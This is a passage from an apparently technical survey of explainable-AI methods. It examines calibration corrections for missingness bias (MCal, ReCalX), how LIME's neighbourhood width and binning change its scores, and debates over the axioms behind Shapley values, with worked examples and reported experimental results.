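MCal's developers tested it on eight medical datasets. They used the vision transformer ViT-B16 for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for multiple-choice exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tabular data. They replaced image patches with black, words with a made-up placeholder, and tabular values with the column average. The table gives the missingness bias in nats, averaged over removal rates.

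| Data | Uncorrected | Retrained on altered inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
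| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal did better than retraining on every dataset except the brain scans. But MCal had the advantage of a separate map for each removal rate, while each retrained model had to handle all rates at once. The developers report that a single MCal map usually does worse than retraining, although either can do better after longer training.

Built-in ways of handling missing features were less reliable. Making the vision transformer ignore hidden patches reduced the bias only slightly on two image datasets and increased it on brain scans, to 0.140. XGBoost's own treatment of missing values raised the bias on fetal heart records from 0.106 to 0.285.

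Small differences between such figures mean little. The developers also tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number. This can't change which class ranks first, so it should leave the missingness bias unchanged, yet the reported figure for chest X-rays is 0.165 instead of 0.170. On most of the datasets, MCal's improvement is far too large to be noise of this kind.

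The developers conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of the model's outputs. Their results support this for the models they tested, especially because the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate, at every removal rate on the three datasets for which they show accuracy. But a map on the logits can only use information that the logits still contain. If black patches made a model produce the same logits for every image, no such map could separate the tumours from the healthy scans. The map also has m² + m parameters for m classes, which is 20 for the four classes of brain scan but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When there are many classes, the developers suggest penalising large parameters or using a simpler W.

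There is less evidence that the explanations improve. When the developers kept only the features of brain scans that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, the corrected model's confidence fell less than the uncorrected model's. However, MCal trains the corrected model to repeat its original prediction on altered inputs, so its confidence should fall less whichever features remain, even random ones. The test doesn't separate this effect from that of a better ranking.

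In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about a drug's side effects. The higher score makes medical sense, but this is one selected example, and the method's developers call for expert checks. The case study does show that the method can work through an online service, provided the service returns logits.

As with retrained models, a critic can object that these explanations may not hold for the original model, because the scores also depend on the correction. MCal's developers treat the corrected model as the one to be deployed, but this answers the objection only where people deploy the corrected model.

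### Calibration as a condition for good explanations

ReCalX grew out of research on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a class a probability of 0.7. More exactly, for every class k and every probability p,

P( true class is k | model gives k probability p ) = p.

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether calibration changes the heat maps that explain image classifiers. They calibrated five classifiers on complete images and changed nothing else. The heat maps changed most for RISE and for Fong and Vedaldi's search for the smallest destructive mask. The heat maps also became smoother, and blurring their highest-ranked pixels reduced the classifiers' confidence faster. One of the two calibration methods fitted a matrix and a vector, much as MCal does,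 but on complete images and their true labels.

Decker and colleagues argue that calibrating on complete inputs is not enough, because an explanation depends on the outputs for altered ones. They support this with a formula for explanations of a model's error over a whole dataset. Let v(S) be the reduction in average cross-entropy when the model sees the features in S instead of none. Then

v(S) = B + I(S) − C(S).

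I(S) is the mutual information between the model's output and the true class, or how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. C(S) is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the true class frequencies for a given output and the probabilities in that output. B is the divergence between the overall class frequencies and the output when everything is hidden, so it is the same for every S.

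Suppose two classes are equally common and the model outputs 0.5 when everything is hidden, so B is 0. Given S, the model always assigns one class a probability of 0.9, but that class is correct only 60% of the time. The output carries 0.02 nats of information and has a calibration error of 0.31 nats, so v(S) is −0.29. The features in S appear to harm the model even though they help it predict the class. If the model assigned its predicted class a probability of 0.6 instead, the calibration error would be 0 and v(S) would be 0.02.

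Calibration is necessary if v(S) is to measure information, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the information in its input well. A model that output the overall class frequencies for every altered input would be perfectly calibrated, but all its features would score zero.

### One temperature for each removal level

ReCalX corrects confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. If one of two classes has a logit 3 higher than the other, its probability is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2.

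Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) set out the algorithm in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*. The algorithm divides the share of hidden features into ten equal ranges. For each range, the user makes several altered versions of each validation example, hiding a share of features within that range, and finds the temperature T that minimises the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the true labels. During the explanation, each altered input gets the temperature for its range. In the experiments, 200 examples with ten altered versions each were enough to fit each temperature.

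Unlike MCal, ReCalX needs true labels and can't change the predicted class. If black squares make a classifier predict "crossword puzzle" for a photograph of a flatworm, ReCalX can lower the confidence of that prediction, but "crossword puzzle" will still be the top prediction. By MCal's measure, ReCalX does not reduce missingness bias.

Decker and colleagues consider this an advantage and use it to answer the objection that a correction changes what the user is explaining. They require a correction to be "information-preserving", meaning that the corrected output carries as much information about the true class as the original did. Temperature scaling meets this condition and also keeps the order of the classes. But the condition alone is weak, since swapping the names of two classes would also meet it. ReCalX also changes the probabilities from which SHAP and LIME compute their scores.

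The effect of recalibration depends on the explanation method. Occlusion hides one feature at a time, so all its altered inputs get the same temperature, and in a two-class model the features keep their ranking. LIME and SHAP combine altered inputs that have different temperatures, so their rankings can change.

The gains in calibration are large. For four ImageNet classifiers, with zeros in place of the hidden pixels, Decker and colleagues report these calibration errors at the worst removal level:

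| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP (matches images to text) | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped three of the models but made the vision transformer worse, which supports fitting on altered inputs. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the worst error by 7% to 92%.

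The explanations improved less. On a dataset about electricity prices, the researchers removed the three features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they used ReCalX to choose the features and by 24% when they didn't. With ReCalX, the scores also changed less when the researchers made tiny changes to an image, but stability alone doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a method that always gave the same scores would be even more stable.

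In the earlier paper, Decker and colleagues compared the scores with records of which parts of an image people consider important. The rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet's Shapley values, and from 0.193 to 0.210 for LIME. The share of positive scores inside a box around the object rose by about two percentage points for Shapley values and by less than one for LIME. These changes are small, and a model may rely on things that people ignore.

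### Right on average, wrong for each input

Calibration is a property of groups of inputs, but an explanation of one prediction depends on particular altered inputs. Good average calibration doesn't show that the model's output for any one of them is sensible.

The model that returns x₁ shows how this can happen. Half the records are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and the user hides one feature at random by setting it to 0. Three quarters of the altered inputs then get an output of 0. One in three of these came from a (1, 1) record, so a perfectly calibrated correction replaces the output 0 with a probability of 1/3. But these inputs are either (0, 0), which always came from a (0, 0) record, or (0, 1), which always came from a (1, 1) record. The right probabilities are 0 and 1 respectively, so 1/3 is wrong for both.

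The correction also changes the explanation. At (1, 1), occlusion gives x₁ a score of 1 without the correction and 2/3 with it, while x₂ scores 0 either way. The model itself is unchanged and still outputs 0 at (0, 1). Because the corrected output of 1/3 is below one half, the predicted classes still split 75/25, and the missingness bias remains 0.13 nats despite perfect calibration.

Decker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can evaluate calibration for a single input. Their response is a theorem about how far a single explanation can differ from the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores is at most

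2 · (largest calibration error) + √( 8 ln(1/δ) ).

This bound is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), its second term is about 4.9 even if the calibration error is zero. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4. MCal's developers offer no solution to the problem of single inputs.

A user can at least check for the problem by measuring calibration separately within groups of altered inputs. With brain scans, the tumour could be covered in one group and only healthy tissue in the other. If the corrected model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the overall figure hides both errors, and an explanation that compares covering the tumour with covering healthy tissue will contain them.

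## Sampling around a case and fitting a local linear model

Correcting a model's outputs doesn't determine which altered inputs LIME should use. LIME fits its surrogate near the case, but someone has to define "near" by choosing how to draw the samples, how to weight them by distance, how quickly the weights fall, whether to sort numbers into bins, and how many samples to draw. Users often leave these choices to the software, and a different choice can reverse the sign of a score.

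### How the spread of the samples changes the slope

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x³ − 3x, and explain its output at x = 0. The curve slopes down through 0 with a gradient of −3, levels out at x = −1 and x = 1, and rises steeply beyond them. Draw samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line to the outputs without any further weighting. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. The average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so

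slope = (3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3.

| Spread of the samples (s) | Fitted slope | Share of the output's variance that the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 93% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 46% |

Each line is the best fit to its samples. With s = 0.5, a user would conclude that raising x lowers the output, with s = 1 that x doesn't matter, and with s = 2 that raising x raises the output. Drawing more samples would not help, because these slopes are already the limits as the number of samples grows. Comparing the surrogate with the model at the case would not help either, because both equal 0 at x = 0 for every s.

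The gradient of f is 3x² − 3, and its average over the samples is 3s² − 3, the same as the fitted slope. For smooth models in general, the fitted slope is the average gradient across the neighbourhood when the samples follow a normal distribution. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) cites a related result by Tan and colleagues, that LIME's formula covers both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input.

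The right s therefore depends on the question. Finding the effect of a tiny change in x requires a small s, while finding what happens as x varies across the whole dataset requires a large one. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat locality as a modelling assumption and not just a matter of geometry.

For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the choice of width makes no difference. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients if it centres normally distributed samples on the case, draws enough of them and does no binning. But people rarely need LIME to explain a linear model. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* applies LIME to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on a wavy curve. At one point on the curve, the forest's local slope was about −4.5. LIME recovered that slope with a width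 of 0.08, but with a width of 2 its average slope was 0.64.

### The default neighbourhood

The documentation of the LIME package for Python gives these defaults for tables:

| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 |
| Numerical columns | Sorted into quartiles |
| Width of the distance weights | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression, a linear fit that shrinks the coefficients slightly |
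| Features in the explanation | At most 10 |

According to Kopper, the R version sets the width to the square root of the number of features, which is a third larger. Two analysts who accept the defaults can therefore use different neighbourhoods.

If the user switches off the binning, the Python package by default draws each numerical column from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, not on the case, so only the weights make the explanation local. An option moves the centre to the case. The package uses LIME's usual distance weights with an extra factor of 2 in the exponent's denominator, exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. Weighting normal samples this way has the same effect on the fit as drawing them from a narrower normal distribution centred between the data's mean and the case.

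In the cubic example, the default width for one column is 0.75. If the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fitted slope at x = 0 is −1.92. If the mean is 2 instead, the fitted slope is −0.36, even though the model, the case and the settings are the same. The model's gradient at x = 0 is −3.

A narrower width would bring the slope closer to −3, but in a table with many columns it would also effectively discard most of the samples. Suppose there are 20 independent columns, each with standard deviation 1, and the case is average in all of them. With a width of 1, the 5,000 weighted samples are equivalent to only about 280 equally weighted ones. With a width of 0.5, a handful of samples carry almost all the weight. This is a good reason for the default width to grow with the number of columns, but a larger width also makes the neighbourhood larger.

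The neighbourhood is wider still with binning on, which is the default. To create an altered input, the software picks a random quartile for each column independently and draws a value from it. The switch for a column is 1 if the altered value falls in the same quartile as the case's value, and the distance depends only on how many columns have changed quartile. If the top quartile starts at age 48, a change from 47 to 49 increases the distance by a full step, but a change from 49 to 90 doesn't increase it at all.

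In a table with 20 columns, a typical altered input differs from the case in 15 of them and gets a weight of 0.51. Most of the weights lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so inputs that resemble the case count only slightly more than the others. The default explanation for such a table is local mainly in that it depends on which quartiles the case's values fall into.

### Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas

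For its first four years, LIME had no mathematical theory of what its coefficients measure. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, provided one for a simplified version that explains a linear model. They drew the samples from a single normal distribution, sorted each feature into bins, and weighted the samples by straight-line distance from the case. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature j settles at a value that simplifies to

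aⱼ · (average of xⱼ inside the case's bin − average of xⱼ outside it),

where aⱼ is the model's own coefficient and the averages count each sample by its weight.

In the formula, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ on tabular data with ten features, only x₁ and x₂ got nonzero scores, apart from sampling noise. The two scores were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both features. Their sizes differ because the multiplier in brackets depends on where the case lies within its bin for each feature.

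That multiplier can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the score of x₂ disappeared while x₁ kept a nonzero score. The same thing can happen with the model f(x) = x when the samples follow a standard normal distribution and the case is x = 0.6, near the top of the quartile bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. With a very large width, the coefficient is 0.43. It falls to 0.05 at a width of 1, reaches zero at about 0.88, and is −0.25 at a width of 0.5. Narrowing the weights moves their centre towards 0.6, so the samples just above the bin come to outweigh those below it, and the average output outside the bin rises above the average inside. A reader would take the score of −0.25 to mean that raising x lowers the model's output, when it actually raises it.

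The default software measures distance in changed bins instead of original units, so Garreau and von Luxburg analysed it separately in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). Their new formula covers any model with bounded outputs. When the width is large enough for the weights to be nearly equal, the coefficient of a feature is approximately

average output with the feature in the case's bin − average output with the feature in any other bin.

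The other features vary over their whole range in both averages. The coefficient is therefore a comparison between bins and not a slope.

For a linear model, the width no longer affects the coefficients under the default rule, but the number of bins does. Suppose f(x) = x, the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case is x = 1. With four bins, the average is 2.5 in the case's bin and −0.83 in the others, so the score is 3.33. With five bins, the case falls in the middle bin and both averages are 0, so the score is 0. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg brought every score close to zero by using five bins instead of four.

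They regard this as a defect, because a technical setting can remove a feature that matters from the explanation. The zero does make sense as a comparison between bins, since a middling value of x produces a middling output. Marginal SHAP also gives zero to a feature of a linear model when its value is average. But a bar of length zero looks the same whether the feature's value is average or the model doesn't use the feature.

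The formula has three more consequences. Two cases that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different outputs, and two almost identical cases on either side of a bin boundary can get very different explanations. For non-linear models, changing the width can still reverse the sign of a feature's score, as it did for one feature of a model trained on wine data. A feature can also get a high score in a region where the model's output is constant. For example, a model with two features might output 1 in one of the 16 boxes formed by the quartiles and 0 elsewhere. If the case lies in a distant box but in the same quartile of feature 1 as the box with output 1, feature 1 scores 0.25 when the weights are equal, although the output is 0 everywhere around the case. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible in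 tables with many features, where these alignments are rarer.

Later work extended the theory to LIME's text and image versions, which switch words or patches off instead of using bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) studied linear models that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. At the default settings, LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, a patch's score resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

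These results answer part of the charge that LIME has no foundations. LIME computes a definite quantity, and for simple models anyone can calculate it in advance and check that it makes sense. But the theory does not justify the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg wrote of the width that "the quest for a founded heuristic is still open", and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width or the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width because the coefficients vanish or behave erratically at small ones. This makes the scores more predictable but less local.

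### Accuracy near the case

A surrogate can fit its samples well on average and still fit poorly near the case. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (November 2026), Christopher Burger compared the two fits using a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He chose 50 cases where the network was almost undecided and drew normal samples with standard deviation 1 around each. Without using the LIME software, he then fitted a logistic surrogate, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability, to each set of samples. On new samples, the mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 overall but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the case.

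The problem has little effect on the overall figure because only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, while 78.3% were more than 0.7 away. The share of samples near the case falls quickly as features are added. With ten features and the same sampling rule, fewer than two samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the case. Cases on the boundary between classes are a hard test, and narrower sampling might have improved the fit, but people often want explanations for these close decisions.

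Burger also checked whether samples obeyed physical rules, using five numerical columns of the Adult census table. Adding independent normal noise to a record broke a rule in 72.9% of samples, and adding noise that preserved the correlations between columns broke one in 73.2%. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. For a person who has neither, each value has a 50% chance of turning negative, so at least one will be negative 75% of the time, whatever the model or explanation method.

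In another test, LIME's own sampler broke a rule in only 0.2% of samples. That test used six columns that did not include capital gains or losses, so the two figures don't show that LIME's sampler breaks rules less often. Its samples were also odd in other ways, since 99.9% contained a fractional age or number of working hours and 5.3% fell outside the range of the training data.

The six-column test also compared explanations of a random forest's predictions for 250 people. Burger kept LIME's weighting and regression but changed the source of the samples. One source was the 150 training records nearest to the case. Another was the same records after shuffling each column separately, which breaks the relationships between columns. He switched off LIME's binning throughout and measured each surrogate's error on 50 nearby real records that no surrogate had used.

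| Source of the samples | Squared error on nearby records | Absolute error at the case | Top feature differs from first row | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Neighbours with all columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

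Burger set the detector of unusual samples to flag about a tenth of real records, and it flagged 10.1% of a separate set. It flagged more than three times that share of LIME's samples, which supports the objection about unrealistic inputs. However, unlike the other samplers, LIME's covered the whole population instead of a neighbourhood, spread its samples more widely and ignored relationships between columns, so Burger does not attribute the worse fit to any one of these differences. A surrogate fitted to the whole population is also at a disadvantage when tested on nearby records, much as the line with s = 2 would be in the cubic example.

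Shuffling changed only the relationships between columns, and the result is awkward for both critics and defenders of LIME. It changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases but left the error on nearby records almost unchanged and reduced the error at the case itself. The loss of realism therefore did little measurable harm to fidelity in this test. But high fidelity did not determine the top feature, since two surrogates could imitate the forest equally well and rank its features differently.

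### Variation between runs

Part of that disagreement is due to chance. Drawing the real neighbours a second time, with everything else the same, changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases. Any study of how a setting affects LIME has to allow for this variation.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) studied a common step in preparing data, sorting ages into bins before they reach the model. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and kept it fixed while replacing every age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins of equal width or equal numbers of people. The study explained 120 predictions with SHAP and LIME, with LIME's own binning turned off, and compared each change in the score for age with the change from running the same method again.

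SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise across the six conditions. LIME's score changed by more than its rerun noise in only two conditions, both with three bins. Without the reruns, a reader might have attributed all six changes in LIME's scores to the binning. Patel points out that binning may still have had an effect in the other four conditions, because the comparison used the same random samples before and after binning. Any such effect is smaller than the difference a user would see between two ordinary runs.

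These results do not show that LIME is the more robust method. After rescaling both methods' scores to shares of the total, Patel found that LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's. SHAP may also respond more to binning partly because its scores must, by definition, add up to the change in output, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb part of that change. The three highest-ranked features were usually the same in every condition, so the variation matters more for comparing the sizes of scores than for shortlisting features.

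Switching on LIME's own binning raised the typical share of variance that the surrogate explained from about 0.54 to 0.62. But the surrogate with binning uses quartiles, while the one without it uses the original numbers, so a user who picks the setting with the better fit also changes what the scores mean.

### Choosing the width and the surrogate

Rerunning LIME with different random seeds is an easy way to detect sampling noise. Drawing more samples or averaging over several runs will reduce that noise. However, reruns don't show whether the neighbourhood was poorly chosen. In the cubic example with s = 1, repeated runs with enough samples will all give a slope close to zero.

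Kopper proposes using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. In one simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a point and 0 beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 gave the right local slope. Below 0.1, the slopes varied widely between runs, and above 0.7 they drifted towards the average over the whole range. The rule is sensible for someone who wants the most local answer. However, the upper limit differed from case to case, and the range of good widths shrank as the simulated relationship became more complicated. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that setting the neighbourhood is especially difficult when there are many features.

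A user can instead report the coefficients at several widths. For the cubic model, slopes of −2.25, 0 and 9 would show that the effect of x reverses farther from the case, which a single slope cannot show.

Another repair is to use a more flexible surrogate. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes some that fit quadratic or piecewise curves. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that, on diabetes and wine data, its variant HF-LIME imitated three kinds of classifier more closely than LIME did at the default width. However, the added flexibility has to suit the model's shape. At x = 0, a quadratic fit to x³ − 3x has the same slope as a linear fit, because the model's symmetry makes the squared term zero. A cubic fit would recover −3 for every s, but it would have the same form as the model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the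 conflict between keeping the surrogate simple enough to read and making it flexible enough to follow the model's local boundaries.

### More realistic samples

Resampling real neighbours avoids impossible inputs, because every sample is an actual record. None of Burger's resampled records broke a physical rule. MAPLE, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, also fits its surrogate to real training records and uses an ensemble of decision trees to weight them.

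This works best where the data are dense. For an unusual person, the 150 nearest records may not be very near, in which case the surrogate will describe how the model treats more typical people. Real neighbours also can't separate the effects of features that always move together. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record and the model returns x₁, a ridge regression will give each half of the credit, as conditional removal does.

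Images have too many pixels for real neighbours to be useful, so *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) extends LIME with a generative model that creates realistic ones. It varies the whole image instead of covering patches. One version uses a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert it back exactly. This version moves the image's numbers part of the way towards a random list and converts the result into a new image. Another version uses a diffusion model, which turns the image into noise and then reconstructs it with some randomness.

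Every patch changes a little, so on/off values no longer describe the altered image. POMELO instead gives each patch a number that is 1 if the patch is unchanged and falls towards 0 as its pixels change. It then fits LIME's usual weighted linear model to these numbers.

Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on a classifier of hair colour in small celebrity portraits. They measured how far altered images lay from the training images in a network's internal features, so a lower score means a more typical image. Real portraits that the network had not seen in training scored 413. Images altered with the flow scored 398 and those altered with the diffusion model scored 415, compared with 611 for grey patches and 717 for black ones. Black patches also made the classifier more likely to predict "black hair", another example of missingness bias.

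Filling each patch with its own average colour is much simpler than using a generator. It scored 423, close to the generators' scores, and its explanations were about ten times as stable between runs as POMELO's. But the average colour of a patch of hair still reveals the hair's colour, so this replacement hides little of what the classifier needs.

POMELO's explanations overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels tests fidelity more directly, but it gave no clear winner, because methods did best when the test filled in the deleted pixels the way their own sampler did. The flow took about 5 seconds to make 1,000 samples and the diffusion model took 35, compared with 2 for ordinary patches. Both models also need the classifier's training images or similar ones.

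Ademi and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of relying on patterns the generator learned from the data. If every blond person in the training images had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. The researchers consider this useful for finding accidental patterns in the data, but the eyes would score highly even if the classifier ignored them.

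## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Unlike LIME's settings, SHAP's averaging formula follows from a theorem. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a team's earnings meets four conditions, or axioms. His theorem, like Lundberg and Lee's later version, takes the value function as given. It justifies the formula only if you want scores that meet its conditions.

### The axioms and the theorem

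Whitehouse and colleagues state the axioms as follows, for a value function v:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v of all the features minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

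To see why these leave only one possible division, split v into pieces, one for each set of features. A set's piece is whatever its features add jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. With two features, the pieces are

m(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

m(2) = v(2) − v(∅)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

Now take a value function with a single piece, worth m(S) when every feature in S is known and 0 otherwise. Features outside S are null players and get zero. The features in S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to m(S). Each therefore gets m(S) divided by the number of features in S. By additivity, a feature's score for the whole of v is the sum of its shares in all the pieces, and this sum equals Shapley's average over orders.

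In the earlier example of x₁·x₂ with independent features, v is 0.25 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when one is known and 1 when both are known. The two individual pieces and the joint piece are each 0.25, so each feature gets its own 0.25 plus half of the joint piece, for a total of 0.375.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem leaves out symmetry because they believed their other conditions implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this is a mistake. For the product of three features at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, always adding the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the third feature the full score of 1 and the others 0. This fixed-order rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The three conditions therefore single out the Shapley value only if symmetry is added.

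### One division for each value function

Sundararajan and Najmi's main complaint is that there are many Shapley values, since each value function has its own, as baseline 0 and random replacement did for x₁·x₂. They add that the axioms constrain the scores in relation to v, while users care about the model f. With conditional removal, v may reflect little of how f uses the features. Suppose each feature value in the case being explained occurs nowhere else in the data. Knowing any one feature then identifies the record, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference from the average output and the rest get nothing. Averaged over all orders, the features get equal scores, whatever the model does with them.

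Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with a Lasso trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features. After they added a little noise to the data, so that values no longer repeated, all ten features got identical scores. The scores broke no axiom, because each feature added the same amount to v. Averaging over similar records reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on a width that the user sets, as with the estimator from Aas and colleagues.

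They also argue that conditional Shapley values break additivity. In their example, nearly all the records are split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the case being explained is a very rare record, (5, 5). For the model y², y scores 22.5. For the model x, y scores 0 because it doesn't appear in the model. For the model y² + x, however, y scores 13.25 rather than the sum, 22.5. This example is weaker than it looks, because the list of features changes between the explanations. If all three explanations include both x and y, y scores 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for y² + x, so the scores do add up.

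To address this, they state the axioms for the model itself. They prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only scores that satisfy additivity, symmetry and the null-player condition in this form, along with two more conditions. One is that changing a feature's units doesn't change its score. The other is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

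This result is stronger than Shapley's for anyone explaining a model, but it doesn't settle which method to use, because replacing the last condition with a rule about proportional shares makes integrated gradients the unique method. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with baseline 0, the output is 216. Baseline Shapley values assign 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi find the second division "a bit more principled" here, although they propose baseline Shapley values.

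The user also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this partly as an advantage. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't change her age, so the user can choose a baseline with the same age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only what she can change.

### Whether the axioms suit an explanation

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question the axioms themselves, beginning with additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms.

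Without additivity, the remaining axioms would also allow a cruder rule that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among everyone else. Applied to a linear model, this rule would usually give a feature with a coefficient of 100 the same score as one with a coefficient of 0.01. By excluding such a rule, additivity makes Shapley values informative about linear models.

When f is the product of d independent features that each average zero, the Shapley value divides the output equally among them. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so each feature scores f(x)/d, whatever its own value. At (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and both features score 0.5. Equal scores are reasonable for showing which features are necessary for the output, since both are equally necessary. They are a poor guide to the effect of changes, because adding 0.1 to the second feature would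 double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by 1%.

Efficiency causes trouble when features overlap, because a fixed total has to be shared among however many features the user lists. Take the product of two independent coin flips again, where A and B score 0.375 each, and add a feature C that always equals B. Under conditional removal, A now scores 0.417, while B and C score 0.167 each. Adding C has lowered B's score and raised A's, although the function's outputs are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C an innocuous one that matches it, two fairness audits of the same function could report different figures.

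*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) responds by giving up symmetry. If C is an effect of B, the average includes only orders in which B comes before C. With equal weight on the three remaining orders, C, the copy, scores 0, B scores 0.333 and A still scores 0.417. Including C therefore still affects the other scores. The user also needs to know which feature is the cause.

Kumar and colleagues then compare Shapley values with the explanations that people give each other. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP in effect explains why the output differs from the average, which may not be the output of any real case. People also prefer necessary causes to merely sufficient ones. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When a long-winged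 beetle has both mutations, people name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was needed on its own. Shapley values with everything absent as the baseline also rank the temperature first, with 2/3 of the credit, but they still give 1/6 to each mutation.

Someone who wants to change an outcome can also misread the scores. Suppose that x follows a standard normal distribution and the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so x scores 2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it, but the large positive score may suggest that a higher x would help.

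This last example has only one feature, so any other division of credit would have had the same problem. It shows the limits of describing a feature's effect with a single number, not a fault in Shapley's axioms. The same is true of the user studies that Kumar and colleagues cite, in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready to use.

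### A decisive feature with a score of zero

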